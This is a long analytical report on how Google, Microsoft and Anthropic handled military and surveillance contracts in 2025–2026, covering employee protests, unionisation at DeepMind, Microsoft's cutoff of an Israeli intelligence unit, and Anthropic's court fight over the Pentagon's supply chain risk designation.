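Customer reactions do not seem to have affected Google's results. Its cloud revenue, which comes mainly from businesses and governments, was 28 percent higher in the first quarter of 2025 than a year earlier. Some customers may have left or never signed up, but too few to slow the growth visibly. Google had only changed a corporate web page, so ordinary users of its search engine had no new weapon or contract to object to.

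Alphabet's share price fell about 7 percent on 5 February, the day after the removal, but this is little evidence that investors were punishing the company for it. The quarterly results Alphabet reported on the evening of the 4th easily explain the fall. Cloud sales had disappointed investors, and the company planned to spend $75 billion that year, mostly on AI equipment, far more than they had expected. Investors who did object to the new principles had little power, because Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold just over half of the shareholder votes.

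Removing the restriction did Google little harm, partly because the political climate had changed since the company published it. By 2025 other AI firms had also relaxed their rules. OpenAI had dropped its general ban on military uses in January 2024, and Meta opened its Llama models to the US military that November. Google's managers could reasonably have concluded from the quiet response to the removal that the company could withstand the trouble an actual contract would cause.

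### The terms of the 2026 contract

Employees had some warning of the 2026 contract. Turner, the DeepMind researcher who later resigned, argued against it over lunch with Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, and sent the chief executive a direct message. Dean had signed a court brief supporting Anthropic in its dispute with the Pentagon, and some Google employees had signed an open letter with OpenAI staff that also supported Anthropic. Turner writes that senior managers had insisted Google wouldn't give in, and that nobody evaluated the limits he had drafted.

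News of the likely deal leaked in late April, and more than 600 employees signed a letter to Pichai opposing it. Google signed the deal anyway, at almost the same time. Breese reports that the "any lawful purpose" term covers planning missions and targeting weapons.

According to the contract, Google does not intend its technology for the two uses that worry critics most, domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons without proper human supervision, and the military "should not" use it for either. Experts told Nolan that this wording puts no enforceable duty on the Pentagon. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal institute LawAI, thought the contract also required Google to remove technical safeguards that blocked lawful government uses. He considered it more permissive than OpenAI's contract, though OpenAI had published only a small part of its own.

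Legal experts told Nolan that US agencies can buy personal data from commercial brokers and have an AI system combine it, which may reveal nearly as much about a person as a wiretap would. A contract that allows every lawful use therefore allows this kind of mass surveillance of citizens, which Americans might assume is illegal.

Even the people who build Gemini can't easily check how the military uses it, whereas the employees who objected to Maven knew which project they were opposing. The DeepMind researcher who spoke anonymously to Nolan complained that improvements to Gemini might now help to harm people, with too little oversight.

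### Google's case for signing

Google told staff in a memo that it "proudly" works with the US military and would continue to do so. Its main public argument, which Hassabis and Manyika made in 2025, is that if democracies need strong armed forces, and armed forces need AI, then a company that refuses to help leaves democracies weaker against China or other rivals. An employee can accept this argument and still disagree with a particular war.

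Another argument is that elected governments and courts should set the limits on what soldiers may do, and that a company adding its own limits overrules them without having been elected. The British government makes a similar argument against Apple's encryption. Protesters can reply that Google is free to choose its customers, and that a law written before modern AI may permit things voters would reject if asked.

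Google could also cite the contract's language on surveillance and autonomous weapons as proof that it shares its employees' concerns. According to Turner, Hassabis insisted after the signing that Google's AI principles "haven't changed". This is defensible if he meant the broad commitment to oversight and human rights, which the 2025 version contains, but that version no longer includes the specific ban on weapons.

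The anonymous researcher conceded that Gemini was too slow and too large to run inside a drone, but he worried that once armed forces are used to buying general-purpose AI with few conditions, companies will find it much harder to add conditions when the models can do more. This seems right to the extent that officials compare contracts, as the Pentagon clearly did when it asked several laboratories for the same term.

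### Resignations and the union drive

The letter against the Pentagon contract had grown to around 1,000 signatures by early May, according to the anonymous researcher. A few people then left publicly. In June a Google director resigned over the contracts, calling the decision "unavoidable" and accusing management of having lost its moral compass (Collins, 2026, *'Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'*). Turner published his reasons for leaving in July, and Liguori resigned on 20 October.

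Liguori had worked on using AI to route electricity more efficiently, and she told Breese she came to see this as "building the nice face of the devil". She knew nothing about Nimbus when she joined in 2023. After returning from maternity leave in August 2025, she wrote to her immediate colleagues asking to discuss the contract at a team meeting. A senior manager refused. She then posted news articles on internal channels, and said moderators deleted those containing the word "genocide" under a policy against aggressive language.

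Her resignation did produce one concession, on a different subject. She disclosed that DeepMind's employment contract barred staff from criticising the company for life. Researchers protested, and Google said it would ease the terms for new hires, according to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (2026). An executive also told the company's British staff that Google would not enforce the clause against people who criticised it after leaving. These concessions took about two weeks. Google had almost nothing to lose by dropping the clause, and no government wanted it kept.

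DeepMind's London staff have meanwhile sought more permanent influence. On 5 May they asked Google to recognise two trade unions, the Communication Workers Union (CWU) and Unite. In a vote of the CWU's members at DeepMind, 98 percent supported the move, but the staff as a whole had not voted (Nolan, 2026, *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*). The campaigners want Google to restore the 2018 pledge, set up an independent ethics body and let individuals refuse work on moral grounds. They also planned "research strikes", in which staff would stop work on core products such as Gemini.

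Google declined to recognise the unions voluntarily but agreed to talks through a public mediation body, according to Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026). In November it also let recruiters from another union, Prospect, into its British offices. This followed a new law giving unions a right of access to workplaces (Stan, *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters*, 2026), so it was not a response to protest.

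By 1 December the London office was preparing for a ballot of about 1,200 people. *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026), a newsletter article sympathetic to the organisers, reports that management now argues a union could negotiate only over matters such as hours and holiday, not over which contracts Google takes. Management has a good case, because an employer compelled by British law to recognise a union has to bargain only over pay, hours and holidays. A union could still ask for a right to refuse military work, but Google could refuse to discuss it.

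### Comparing the letters

Alphabet had about 85,000 employees when the Maven letter circulated and about 190,000 at the end of 2025, so the share of employees who signed fell even more steeply than the number of signatures.

| Letter or petition | Signatures | Approximate workforce | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maven, April 2018 | 4,000 | 85,000 | 4.7% |
| DeepMind's military contracts, May 2024 | nearly 200 | 4,000 (DeepMind only) | 5% |
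| Pentagon contract, late April 2026 | 600 | 190,000 | 0.3% |
| Pentagon contract, early May 2026 | 1,000 | 190,000 | 0.5% |
| Protection from layoffs, July 2026 | 4,500 | 190,000 | 2.4% |

The 2026 letter would have needed about 9,000 signatures to match the Maven letter's share of the workforce. The comparison is imperfect because the press counted the Maven signatures after the letter had circulated for weeks, while the early 2026 figures come from the first days. The workforce figure also includes people in other Alphabet businesses, such as driverless cars. If most of the 2026 signers worked on Gemini, they mattered more to Google than their share of the whole company implies.

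The DeepMind letter of 2024 had support from about the same proportion of DeepMind's employees as the Maven letter had from Alphabet's, and DeepMind's researchers were among the hardest people at the company to replace. The letter still didn't end any contract, so the smaller number of signatures in 2026 can't be the whole reason Google ignored them.

### Why the same methods stopped working

Current and former employees blame layoffs and automation for the silence in the wider company, and these probably explain some of it. Google cut 12,000 jobs in January 2023 and has made smaller cuts since. Employees who fear losing their jobs take a bigger risk when they annoy a manager, and managers may expect AI to replace some of the people who leave.

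It fits DeepMind less well. Steinhorn reports that the laboratory hasn't laid anyone off in years and that its human resources department worries a lot about people leaving. If scarcity alone gave researchers leverage, DeepMind's should have had as much in 2026 as Maven's critics had in 2018, but they may not have used it. DeepMind can easily absorb three public resignations over several months, and a researcher who quits a well-paid job gives up far more than someone who signs a letter.

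Layoffs have given employees another issue to organise around. In July union leaders delivered a petition for job protections with 4,500 signatures to Pichai and three other executives, and more than 100 employees rallied outside the company's headquarters, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *4,500 Google employees sign petition demanding layoff protections* (2026). The petition had over four times as many signatures as the Pentagon letter had in early May. Google employees can still organise on a large scale, at least when their own jobs are at risk.

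The layoff petition also weakens the claim that curbs on internal forums made protest impossible, because its organisers faced the same curbs. The closure of mailing lists, which Laura Nolan described, must have made organising harder, and some employees hadn't even heard of the Pentagon letter. But the petition's organisers had a union with its own channels and probably more time, which suggests that employees can organise despite the curbs if they prepare before a contract leaks.

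By April 2026 OpenAI and xAI had already accepted similar terms, and Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon also did. Google could argue that refusing would change nothing, as it could have in 2018, when it left Maven even though three large rivals had competed for the work. Rivals' contracts probably helped Google more by drawing attention away from it than by supporting this argument. Weeks earlier, OpenAI had faced a customer boycott and a public argument over its deal. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a professor at Cambridge, told Nolan he was disappointed that Google's weaker terms had caused less debate.

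The threat of a government penalty is the clearest difference from 2018. Google signed about two months after the Pentagon moved to label Anthropic a supply chain risk for refusing the same kind of contract term. By then Google had a large cloud business with the government and was fighting federal antitrust cases over search and advertising, so refusing could have put far more at risk than the contract. If the classified work was worth about $200 million, the limit of the 2025 contract, it would have added less than 0.1% to Alphabet's annual revenue of about $400 billion, so the income alone is a weak reason to accept months of internal conflict.

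Google had been seeking defence work for years when it removed its pledge, a year before the Pentagon acted against Anthropic. Its managers seem to have wanted military customers already, so the threat of a penalty can't explain the whole change. Anthropic's treatment then made it dangerous to insist on limits when the Pentagon wanted none. Nobody outside Google knows whether the wish for military customers or the fear of a penalty mattered more to Pichai, and the company hasn't said that it signed out of fear.

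Opinions about defence work had also shifted. Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 and talk of an AI race with China made many people in the industry more willing to help Western armies. Google's workforce more than doubled after 2018, so most current employees joined a company that was already selling to the Pentagon, and some of the strongest critics had resigned or lost their jobs. A low signature count doesn't measure how many of those who stayed approve of the contract, since people also keep quiet because they are afraid or haven't heard of the letter.

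The London ballot is secret, so it will remove some of the fear. But it won't measure only opinions about the military, since someone may vote for a union to get better pay or protection from layoffs. An anonymous survey asking Google's employees directly whether they support the contract would be more informative, and the company could run one within a week.

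## Microsoft's partial withdrawal from an Israeli military unit in 2025

Google dismissed employees who held sit-ins over its Nimbus contract with Israel, and it kept the contract. Microsoft also dismissed employees who protested against its sales to the Israeli military, but in September 2025 it switched off some services for one Israeli unit. Seven weeks earlier, journalists had published evidence that the unit was using Microsoft's servers for mass surveillance, which the company's standard terms already prohibited.

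### No Azure for Apartheid

Microsoft's cloud business, Azure, rents out storage, computing power and AI tools. No Azure for Apartheid is a campaign led by Microsoft workers who want the company to stop selling these services to the Israeli military. On 24 October 2024 two of its members, Abdo Mohamed and Hossam Nasr, held a lunchtime vigil at Microsoft's headquarters in Redmond, Washington, for Palestinians killed in Gaza. Microsoft fired both by phone that evening. The vigil was unauthorised, according to *Microsoft fires employees who organized vigil for Palestinians killed in Gaza* (O'Brien, 2024).

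Press reports soon gave the campaign more material. In February 2025 the Associated Press (AP) reported that the Israeli military's use of Microsoft products had soared after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. It also reported that the military used Azure to compile intercepted calls and messages, which it checked against its own systems for choosing air-strike targets. In May an engineer interrupted a speech by Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, to accuse the company of helping to kill Palestinians.

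That month Microsoft (2025) announced that an internal review and an outside firm had found "no evidence to date" that anyone had used Azure or its AI to harm people in Gaza. It acknowledged that it couldn't see what customers did on their own servers, or what Israel's defence ministry did on other suppliers' clouds. A year of protests had led to a review but hadn't changed what Microsoft sold.

### The archive of phone calls

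On 6 August 2025 the Guardian published an investigation with the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call. It concerned Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit roughly equivalent to the US National Security Agency. The reporters interviewed 11 sources from Microsoft and Israeli intelligence, and the Guardian obtained internal Microsoft documents.

The unit's own servers could hold the calls of tens of thousands of Palestinians it regarded as suspects. Azure allowed it to keep the calls of millions, according to +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians*. The leaked documents suggested that by July 2025 Microsoft's Dutch servers held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data, equivalent to about 200 million hours of audio. This is an upper limit for the call archive there, because dozens of other army units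 also bought Microsoft's cloud services and the reporters couldn't separate the units' data.

Three intelligence sources said the unit had used the archive to plan air strikes in Gaza. Several sources said it had saved Israeli lives by helping to prevent attacks.

Microsoft and the reporters' sources disagreed about how much the company knew. Nadella met the unit's commander in late 2021, and the sources said Nadella supported building a separate area within Azure for the unit. Microsoft replied that he had attended the meeting for ten minutes, that its work with the unit concerned cybersecurity, and that it had not known about the surveillance. One intelligence source thought staff at Microsoft's Israeli subsidiary could easily have guessed, since the unit had told them it was running out of space for audio files. The Israeli army denied that Microsoft had worked with it on storing or processing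 data. This denial is hard to reconcile with Microsoft's statement in May that it sold cloud services to the defence ministry.

On 15 August Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling to investigate, and said its terms prohibited the kind of use the Guardian had described. The campaign then escalated its protests with an encampment at the Redmond headquarters and, on 26 August, a sit-in at the office of Brad Smith, Microsoft's president. Police arrested seven people at the sit-in. Two were current employees, and CTech described the rest as former employees and outside activists. Microsoft fired both employees and two others who had joined the encampment. According to Dawn, the company said the protests had "created significant safety concerns".

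### What Microsoft switched off

Smith announced the restriction to employees on 25 September. The details in the table come from his message, *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* (Smith, 2025), and from Microsoft's final report, *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* (June 2026).

| Status | Services |
|---|---|
| Disabled | "Specified" subscriptions of Israel's defence ministry, including one unit's use of particular cloud storage and AI services |
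| Continued | Cybersecurity work for Israel, and sales to the ministry of software, professional services, Azure cloud services and Azure AI services such as translation |
| Undisclosed | The unit's name, the number of subscriptions and their value |

The press identified the unit as Unit 8200. Microsoft would not tell the AP whether this was right, or how it would stop the military from moving the surveillance to one of its hundreds of other Azure subscriptions, according to the AP story *Microsoft Reduces Israel's Access to Cloud and AI Products*, published in SecurityWeek.

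Investigators had reviewed only Microsoft's own records, such as accounts and emails, not the ministry's files. Smith said they had found evidence supporting "elements of" the Guardian's reporting, including the ministry's use of Dutch storage and of AI services. He thanked the Guardian because its sources outside Microsoft had information that the company could not see under its privacy promises to customers.

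Nasr, one of the two employees fired over the vigil, called the decision a "significant and unprecedented win". He added that Microsoft had disabled only "a small subset of services to only one unit", and that most of its business with the Israeli military continued. Microsoft's own list of continuing sales supports his account, but the company treats those sales as ordinary commercial work under its usual terms, while the campaigners object to supplying the Israeli military at all. Human Rights Watch's *Microsoft should avoid contributing to rights abuses* (2025) takes a middle position and asks the company to suspend any business that contributes to grave abuses.

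### Which pressure mattered

The timing suggests that the press evidence mattered most. The campaign had protested for more than a year without changing what Microsoft sold, but the company acted 50 days after the Guardian's report. Microsoft ordered the Covington review before the encampment and the sit-in began, so neither could have caused it. They may still have influenced the decision a month later. Smith acknowledged in his message that many employees cared about the issue, and the final report mentions concerns from employees, shareholders and the public.

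Insiders may have had more influence as sources than as protesters. The Guardian relied partly on internal documents, and some of the people interviewed came from Microsoft. Leaking is a way to object that signature counts don't include. It also makes managers more likely to expect that outsiders will notice the next breach.

In July 2025, 60 investors also demanded in a letter that Microsoft review how it dealt with customers who misused its AI. Their shares were worth $80 million, or about 0.002 percent of a company worth nearly $4 trillion, so selling them could not have hurt the share price. The letter did little more than add to Microsoft's embarrassment.

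European law could have cost Microsoft much more. In 2022 Israel's Justice Ministry warned that lawsuits abroad might force cloud companies to hand over Israeli data or restrict their services. It cited French and German laws that require companies to check their supply chains for human rights violations, and a similar Dutch proposal. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation also allows fines of up to 4 percent of a company's worldwide revenue for the most serious breaches. For Microsoft that would have been about $11 billion, although regulators rarely impose anything near the maximum. Israeli officials feared legal action, but Microsoft has never said that legal risk affected its decision.

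Microsoft also had little to lose by giving way. In 2023 it expected the partnership with Unit 8200 to bring in hundreds of millions of dollars over five years. A total of $500 million, for example, would be $100 million a year, less than 0.04 percent of the company's revenue, and Microsoft gave up only part of its Israeli military business. Israel had limited means of retaliating, and Microsoft had already lost the bidding for Nimbus. There is also no public sign that the US government threatened the company. Even a modest fear of lawsuits or further leaks could therefore have been enough to prompt the partial withdrawal.

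Customers probably played little part. Azure's revenue grew 40 percent year over year in the quarter from July to September 2025, so any boycott was too small to show up in the growth rate. However, Smith told employees that protecting privacy had "business value" because customers needed to trust the company. He may have been thinking of European governments and businesses, which stored their own data on the same kind of servers.

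### How a written rule helped

Because Microsoft's terms already contained the rule, the campaign's allies only had to establish that Unit 8200 was storing the calls of a whole population, which journalists could investigate. Without the rule, they would have had to persuade the company to adopt a new principle in the middle of a war, against the wishes of a government customer and probably of some employees.

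The rule also let Smith justify the decision without judging the war. He told employees that Microsoft was "not a government or a country" and that it had applied the same principle everywhere for more than two decades. By his account, Microsoft was enforcing a contract with a customer rather than sanctioning Israel. It gave the ministry a chance to show that its use complied with the terms. Google would have had more trouble doing the same under Nimbus, because that contract reportedly bans it from cutting off service.

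But the rule had had no effect on its own for years. Microsoft promises not to look at customers' content, so it can easily miss the surveillance it forbids. Its billing records at least show very large amounts of stored data, but it would be far harder to tell from them whether an officer had used a translated message to choose a target.

A precise rule also seems to work better than a broad one. In May 2025 Microsoft said its terms prohibited any use that "inflicts harm on individuals or organizations". Taken literally, this would stop an army from using Azure in combat, yet Microsoft found that the ministry had complied. The ban on mass surveillance was specific enough that Microsoft could not easily make a similar finding once the details were public.

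In *Microsoft's Crackdown on Unit 8200 Reveals Tech's Intermediary Role*, Stanford legal scholar Yotam Berger (2025) asks whether Microsoft, if it objects to the surveillance programme itself and not just to hosting the recordings, should also worry about the government's use of Word, Excel or Windows. Microsoft hasn't said publicly where it would draw the line.

### Where the recordings went

Unit 8200 seems to have kept its archive. The Times of Israel's *IDF blocked from some Microsoft services after storing surveillance data* cites military officials who said the unit had backed up the data before losing access. Ynetnews' *Microsoft cuts IDF access to cloud system over surveillance program, report says* relays the Guardian's finding that someone had hastily moved the data out of the Netherlands after the August investigation. Sources thought it might be going to Amazon Web Services, but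 neither Amazon nor the army responded to questions about this. Microsoft's final report mentions an apparent plan to use a rival's cloud but cites only press coverage for it. No company or official has publicly confirmed where the recordings are now.

An Israeli security official told the AP that the cut did "no damage" to the military's capabilities, though officials had an obvious reason to play down any harm. Analysts cited in Israel Hayom's *Microsoft cuts Unit 8200 off its cloud and AI services* (2025) expected that moving off Microsoft's services would take time and effort and might temporarily make the unit's analysis less efficient, but would not paralyse it. As with Project Maven, the firm changed what it sold, and its customer probably continued the same work elsewhere.

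The main objection to the cut is that it endangered Israelis. Globes' *Microsoft blocks IDF Unit 8200 from using Azure* argued that the army needs the calls to detect planned attacks. If the unit really lost nothing, the cut did little to endanger Israelis or protect Palestinians. Berger's longer-term concern is that security agencies that see a supplier cut off a customer may avoid private companies, especially foreign ones. A supplier with no such customers has no one to enforce its restrictions on.

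### Microsoft and the protesters in 2026

Microsoft closed its inquiry in June 2026 with the same findings as before. In the final report, it announced no further cuts and didn't say it had restored any of the disabled services.

Microsoft promised changes to how it handles such contracts. It is strengthening its checks before signing national security deals and will periodically review how its policies apply as conflicts change. Employees can report suspected misuse of its technology anonymously through an internal portal, which might alert managers to problems before newspapers report them. The company is also reviewing how it manages security clearances in some countries outside the United States, which could matter because employees with a clearance may know things about a customer that they can't legally tell colleagues at headquarters.

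The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation* pointed out that the report does not mention staff departures at Microsoft's Israeli subsidiary, and that nobody examined the military data itself. The digital-rights group EFF viewed Microsoft more favorably, contrasting its suspension of services and changes of leadership with the inaction of Google and Amazon.

The dismissed employees have had less success. Smith's September message didn't mention them. A lawyer at the US National Labor Relations Board, which enforces employees' right to organise, concluded that Microsoft acted legally when it fired two workers over a Gaza protest at its headquarters, apparently the 2024 vigil. The lawyer found that the protest wasn't clearly enough connected to their own work, according to Law360's *NLRB Atty. OKs Microsoft's Gaza Protest Firings*. On that reading of the law,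 employees have much weaker protection when they object to what a customer does with their product than when they object to their pay.

The campaign continued after they no longer worked at Microsoft. KIRO 7's *One year after protest, organizers say Microsoft still needs to cut ties* (2026) reported that protesters disrupted the company's developer conference in June 2026 for the third year in a row, and that in August organisers were still demanding that it cut its ties with the Israeli military. Nine months after the restriction, a Microsoft technician in Italy also resigned over the company's support for Unit 8200 and urged colleagues to use their power over the technology they build, according to ynet's *הצטרפו לאינתיפאדת עובדים. מיקרוסופט מזינה רצח עם בפלסטין* (2026).

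On 7 December two advocacy groups, The Rights Forum and Ekō, asked the Dutch data protection authority to act against Microsoft over a different Israeli system, the Al Munasseq app. Palestinians must use the app to request permits for work, medical care or family visits. The groups say Microsoft's Dutch servers handle some of its main functions, including one that makes permit holders send a selfie with their location to prove they have returned to the West Bank. Joop's *Israëlische apartheids-app voor Palestijnen draait op Nederlandse Microsoft-servers* reports that the groups' evidence came from a whistleblower inside Microsoft and that Amnesty International's technical staff examined it.

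Microsoft said it took the allegations seriously and would answer the regulator's questions. It added that all customers must follow its terms, but that for data protection reasons it does not monitor what they run on its servers (Federalna's *Grupe za ljudska prava optužuju Microsoft da omogućava izraelski nadzor Palestinaca* (2026)). The Dutch authority can order a company to hand over information, which the Guardian could not do in 2025.

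## Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms in 2026

Microsoft enforced a rule already in its terms, against a foreign customer with little power to retaliate. Anthropic kept two restrictions that its own government wanted removed, though that government could punish it for refusing, and lost its military business. Its revenue kept growing quickly, mostly for reasons unrelated to the refusal.

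### The contract and the two restrictions

Judge Rita Lin recounted the dispute's history in *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

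Military users had looser rules than ordinary customers and could, for example, use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. Anthropic's terms still ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and attacks targets without a human decision. Anthropic couldn't see the military's prompts or switch off a model it had delivered, so it had no technical way to check or enforce the restrictions the two sides were disputing.

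The two restrictions still allowed a great deal of military work. In *AI, at a Crossroads*, the newsletter writer edgyoptimist relays reports that the military used Claude in targeting systems during the war against Iran. According to the Pentagon, an Anthropic executive questioned Claude's role in one operation, but Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told officials that the company had no objection. Google's 2018 pledge, as written, was much broader and ruled out weapons in general.

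### From the January directive to the designation

In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon wanted to put Claude on GenAI.mil, its internal AI platform. The department told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept two, on surveillance and autonomous weapons. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" term into every contract for AI services.

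Amodei argued in emails to Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that AI makes possible new kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. The weapons argument could stop applying as models improve. That is less likely for the surveillance argument, especially since Anthropic later called mass domestic surveillance a violation of fundamental rights.

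Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. By Anthropic's account, which the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable". He then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the term. If it refused, he would designate the company a supply chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, because the designation implies that Claude is a danger to national security, while using the Act implies that it is essential.

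Amodei refused publicly on 26 February, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree. The next afternoon, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving agencies such as the Pentagon up to six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from "any commercial activity with Anthropic". The formal letter Anthropic received on 4 March was narrower and excluded the company from contracts for national security systems.

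### Who should set the limits

The Pentagon mainly argued that elected leaders should decide how the military uses its tools. Michigan Public's *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk* quotes its statement that a supplier must not "insert itself into the chain of command" by restricting lawful use. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports Trump's agenda, makes a more careful version of this argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026). He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a supplier keeping control over lawful uses of software the military relies on.

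This objection is strongest in an emergency. Michael said Anthropic's leaders told him in December that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time if it needed an exception to a restriction. A commander under attack can't wait for a company to return a call. Anthropic was offering to relax its rules in such a case, but it would still have made the decision itself.

Amodei replied that the restrictions covered "high-level usage areas, and not operational decision-making". He had also offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. A company that won't sell its product for one purpose doesn't control a military operation if the buyer can go elsewhere. The Pentagon's argument is therefore a good reason to end the contract, but a much weaker reason to stop Anthropic from selling to contractors for non-military work.

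### What the government took away

Within days, federal agencies including the Treasury, the State Department, the Department of Health and Human Services and the Department of Veterans Affairs cancelled or blocked access to Claude, and the agency responsible for the nuclear stockpile issued stop-work orders.

Contractors reacted less uniformly. Lockheed Martin said it would follow the president's direction and find other suppliers, and that it expected "minimal impacts". Microsoft's lawyers concluded that the company could keep working with Anthropic on projects unrelated to defence. Palantir, which runs Maven's software, said in March that it would go on using Claude. One partner replaced Claude with a competitor's model on a contract with the Food and Drug Administration, which has no military role. More than 100 business customers told Anthropic they were worried about being associated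 with it.

Anthropic told the court that, if the measures stood in full, it would lose 50 to 100 percent of its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related clients. It forecast that its 2026 revenue would fall by "multiple billions of dollars". Amodei (2026) was much calmer when addressing customers, writing on 5 March in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that the designation did not affect the "vast majority" of them. Anthropic had an obvious motive to convince the judge and to reassure customers, but the statements are compatible because Amodei was interpreting the narrow letter, while the forecast also covered Hegseth's wider ban.

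Nobody found out whether the forecast was right, because on 26 March Lin suspended the measures before her, including Trump's order and Hegseth's ban on contractors. Most of the threatened loss came from the ban on contractors, which was in force for less than four weeks. The military agreement alone was worth at most $100 million a year, about 0.7 percent of Anthropic's annualised revenue in February.

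Anthropic had another dispute with the government in June, when the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company took both offline (Fortune, 2026). The Commerce Department's motives may have differed from the Pentagon's, but a business deciding whether to depend on Claude would have had reason to worry about both disputes.

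### Revenue since the refusal

Anthropic's revenue rose so fast in 2026 that the lost government work doesn't show in the totals. The first and fourth figures in the table come from Weiss Ratings' *Anthropic's $2 Trillion IPO Faces a Risk Wall Street Missed*, and the second and third come from a summary by Particle News. The last figure is four times the $17 billion in third-quarter revenue that Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*.

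| Period | Annualised revenue |
|---|---|
| End of 2025 | about $9 billion |
| February 2026 | about $14 billion |
| Around 1 June 2026 | $47 billion |
| July 2026 | over $65 billion |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $68 billion |

The revenue figures are too rough to show whether the refusal affected growth. Revenue was already growing very quickly before the refusal. If the February figure dates from the middle of the month, revenue grew by about a third each month before the refusal and by about 40 percent each month from then until June. If it dates from the start of the month, growth was slower after the refusal than before.

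Businesses bought Claude largely because it was useful for work, particularly programming. Anthropic said in February that annualised revenue from Claude Code, its programming tool, had more than doubled since the start of the year to over $2.5 billion. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) attributed the company's lead over OpenAI largely to its early focus on business customers.

Consumers did respond to the refusal, and more than a million people a day signed up for Claude in the first week of March. But even nearly 14 million new subscribers paying $20 a month would explain only about a tenth of the $33 billion rise between February and June. Some business customers may have admired the refusal, or trusted the company more with their data because of it. Others may have bought less because they feared trouble with the government, and sales totals can't separate these groups.

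Fortune (2026) reported that investors disagreed about the standoff in early March. Anthropic had recently raised money at a valuation of $380 billion. *Anthropic confidentially files its S-1 first* (Garfinkle, 2026) reports that a new funding round valued the company at about $965 billion less than three months after the designation. The investors in that round evidently thought Anthropic could survive the dispute. The valuation doesn't show that they approved of the refusal, since they might have paid more if the company had been on good terms with the Pentagon.

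When Anthropic filed to go public in October, it warned that the dispute could cause "significant reputational harm" however the litigation ended, and that customers might delay purchases, buy nothing or demand extra protection in their contracts (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). It also told investors that its views on AI safety could bring "political backlash" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety*). Companies list many risks in such filings to protect themselves from lawsuits, so these warnings are not forecasts. Still, they show that Anthropic's lawyers thought its stance could put customers off as well as attract them.

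### The August and September rulings

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, which sent the dispute to two courts. Lin heard the challenges to Trump's order, Hegseth's ban on contractors, and the designation under a 2010 law on Pentagon purchasing. Only the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, could hear the challenge to the designation under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018.

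| Government action | Main effect | Latest ruling |
|---|---|---|
| Trump's order, 27 February | Federal agencies stop using Claude | Unlawful (Lin, August) |
| Hegseth's ban, 27 February | Military contractors stop all business with Anthropic | Unlawful (Lin, August) |
| Designation under the 2010 law | Excludes Anthropic from national security systems | Unlawful (Lin, August) |
| Designation under the 2018 law | Bars Claude from the military's systems and contractors' work on them | Lawful (D.C. Circuit, September) |

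On 27 August Lin ruled that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech, in violation of the First Amendment. To win, Anthropic had to show that it had engaged in protected speech, that the government's actions would discourage an ordinary person from speaking, and that its speech was a substantial reason for those actions. Even then, the government could have won by proving that it would have taken the same actions without that speech.

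The best evidence against the government was what its own officials had said. Hegseth had accused Anthropic of "arrogance", and Michael had written in the memo justifying the designation that the risk increased as the company became more hostile in the press. The restrictions had been in place for two years without anyone at the Pentagon calling them a security risk. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael wrote to Amodei in an email about a draft contract, "I think we are very close here."

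The government argued that it would have acted the same way if Anthropic had refused quietly, but Lin found that it hadn't proved this. She also ruled that Anthropic should have had a chance to respond before the penalties took effect, and that the 2010 law was meant to address sabotage by adversaries and didn't authorise a ban on contractors' unrelated business. She rejected the company's separate claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, and noted that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

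The D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result on 25 September, in case No. 26-1049. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, wrote that the Pentagon had "ample support" for treating Claude as a risk. The 2018 law covers the risk that someone will "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a system. Anthropic argued that these words implied hostile intent, but the majority read "manipulate" as simply to arrange or control something skilfully. It held that what mattered was "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it", according to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an analysis by a technology trade association that opposes the ruling.

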